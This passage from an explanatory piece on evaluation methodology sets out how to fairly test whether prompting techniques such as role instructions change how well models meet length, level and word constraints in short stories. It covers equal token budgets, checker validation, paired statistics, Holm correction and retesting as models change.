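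Each topic should keep the same wording in all four prompts, so that every comparison is paired. The researcher should fix the five wordings before seeing any results and shouldn't polish one technique more than another. Otherwise, the experiment would compare the best of many role instructions with a single plain prompt. The wordings also have to be the same in every model. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), which describes how a company moves its products to new models, warns that a prompt written for one model can make another look worse than it is. That would be a problem if the goal were to choose a model, but this experiment tests whether the same advice works in all four models, which requires identical prompts.

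Thinking mode should have the same setting throughout. Testing it both on and off would double the number of stories and limit the choice to models that let users switch it off.

### Equal budgets and working checkers

A step-by-step prompt makes the model write more, so each story costs more. A fair test should therefore compare it with other ways to use the same number of tokens. Suppose the step-by-step reply is three times as long as a plain one. The teacher could instead request three plain stories and keep one that passes the checker, which raises a 30% pass rate to 66% if the stories succeed independently. The step-by-step prompt would then have to beat 66% rather than 30% to justify its extra cost. The experiment should compare it with both one plain story and three, because not every user has a checker.

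The maximum reply length must also be the same for every prompt and high enough that no reply is cut off. In Karmakar and Chatterjee's tests, a 256-token limit caused problems for one model, which repeated itself until it was cut off. The program that searched its text for the answer recovered only 76% of the lost accuracy, compared with 99.9% when the model had to choose a letter.

Someone should then compare the checker's decisions with a careful reading of perhaps 50 replies from each prompt. Each prompt needs its own sample because the errors that matter are those that affect one technique more than another, such as counting a plan as part of the story. Checking 200 replies to the plain prompt alone would miss these. The requests need checking too. Dong and colleagues found several faulty prompts in IFEval, although its makers had edited every prompt by hand. One required the letter "o"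 at least six times, but its checker accepted only replies with fewer than six. Another required the reply to repeat a sentence containing commas word for word, but also banned commas.

A classifier would check the level, and people should also grade a sample of stories from every prompt. If the classifier is equally inaccurate for all four prompts, its errors mostly make differences harder to see. But if the lively style that a role produces skews its ratings, the results could show a difference that doesn't exist.

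### Analysing the results

The test should report results separately for length, level and required words. A role instruction might help the model match the level but make it miss the word count more often, and a combined score could then show no change. It is still worth reporting how often the output meets every constraint, since the teacher needs all of them met.

Compliance with an exact length may be too low to fall much further. In the tests of revision with a word counter, no model met every requirement in more than 7.3% of its first drafts. If the plain prompt succeeds 3% of the time, even a very harmful technique can lower that rate by only 3 percentage points. The experiment should therefore also record how far each story is from 100 words and whether it falls between 90 and 110.

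With three stories for each topic, there is no longer a single pass or fail per prompt, so McNemar's test doesn't apply directly. An alternative is to calculate the share of the three stories that pass with each prompt, find the difference for each topic, and average it over the 200 topics. A paired t-test or a bootstrap over topics then shows how uncertain the average is. The 600 stories in each condition can't be treated as independent results, because stories on the same topic have a lot in common.

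Repeated samples are worthwhile. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) describes a paired comparison on 164 questions in which averaging over several answers reduces the smallest detectable difference from about 8 points to between 2 and 4. With one story for each of 200 topics, the story experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 7 points, assuming that 12% of results change. Three stories per topic would improve on this, but adding topics would also show whether the effect holds for stories on other topics, which more samples can't do.

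Quality should be scored separately from compliance. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that IFEval++ checks only whether a reply meets the constraints, not whether it is any good. Readers or a judge model should rate the stories without knowing which prompt produced them, and with instructions to ignore the word count. They should rate all the stories, including those that don't comply, because a technique might get the length right mainly on topics that are easy to write about.

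### Many comparisons at once

Comparing three techniques with the plain prompt on three constraints in four models takes 36 tests for the full request alone. If no technique had any effect, about two of the 36 would still be significant at the 5% level. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 84% (1 − 0.95³⁶).

Holm's procedure corrects for this. It sorts the results by probability (p-value) from smallest to largest, then multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one less, and so on. It stops at the first result that is no longer below 5%. *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026) gives an example with four tests. Gemini alone was right on 17 cases and Grok alone on 6, which gives a p-value of 0.035. This was the second smallest of the four, so the procedure multiplied it by three. The adjusted value of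 0.104 is above 5%, so Gemini's apparent lead is no longer significant.

Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026) applied this correction to prompting techniques in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*. They tested GPT-4o mini on six sets of 200 questions, comparing a plain prompt, fixed examples, examples retrieved for each question and an automatically optimized prompt. No technique was best on all six sets, and the best configuration was never significantly better than the runner-up.

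This doesn't show that the techniques are equally good, because the tests compared only the top two configurations in each set, which were often nearly identical. On arithmetic questions, for example, retrieved examples reached 66.0% and the plain prompt 54.5%, but the paper doesn't test that difference. That comparison matters much more to a user deciding whether to add examples.

Correction makes real effects harder to detect, so it helps to choose one main question in advance. If the main question is whether a role makes stories miss the word count, the experiment needs four tests, one for each model, and the smallest p-value has to be below 0.0125 for any effect to count as significant. With 36 tests, it would have to be below 0.0014. The other 32 comparisons can still suggest what to test next.

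### Repeating the test

The results would soon be out of date. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* reports that companies have had to replace the commercial models in their products about once every 12 months. Rudyk and colleagues also recommend retesting prompting techniques with every new model, and the weaknesses of their own comparison don't affect that advice.

A model can also change while its name stays the same. Chlenski and colleagues measured how deleting a sentence from a prompt shifted the answers of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Five repeat runs agreed almost perfectly (a correlation of 1.000), but their correlation with a run from about two months earlier was 0.925. Google may have changed the model or the software that runs it in the meantime. Anyone reporting a result should therefore give the test date as well as the model's name.

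Repeating the experiment takes much less work than setting it up, because the topics, wordings and checkers already exist. To find out whether adding a role also makes a new model miss the word count more often, the teacher's school would need to test only the plain prompt and the one with the role, for a total of 1,200 stories.
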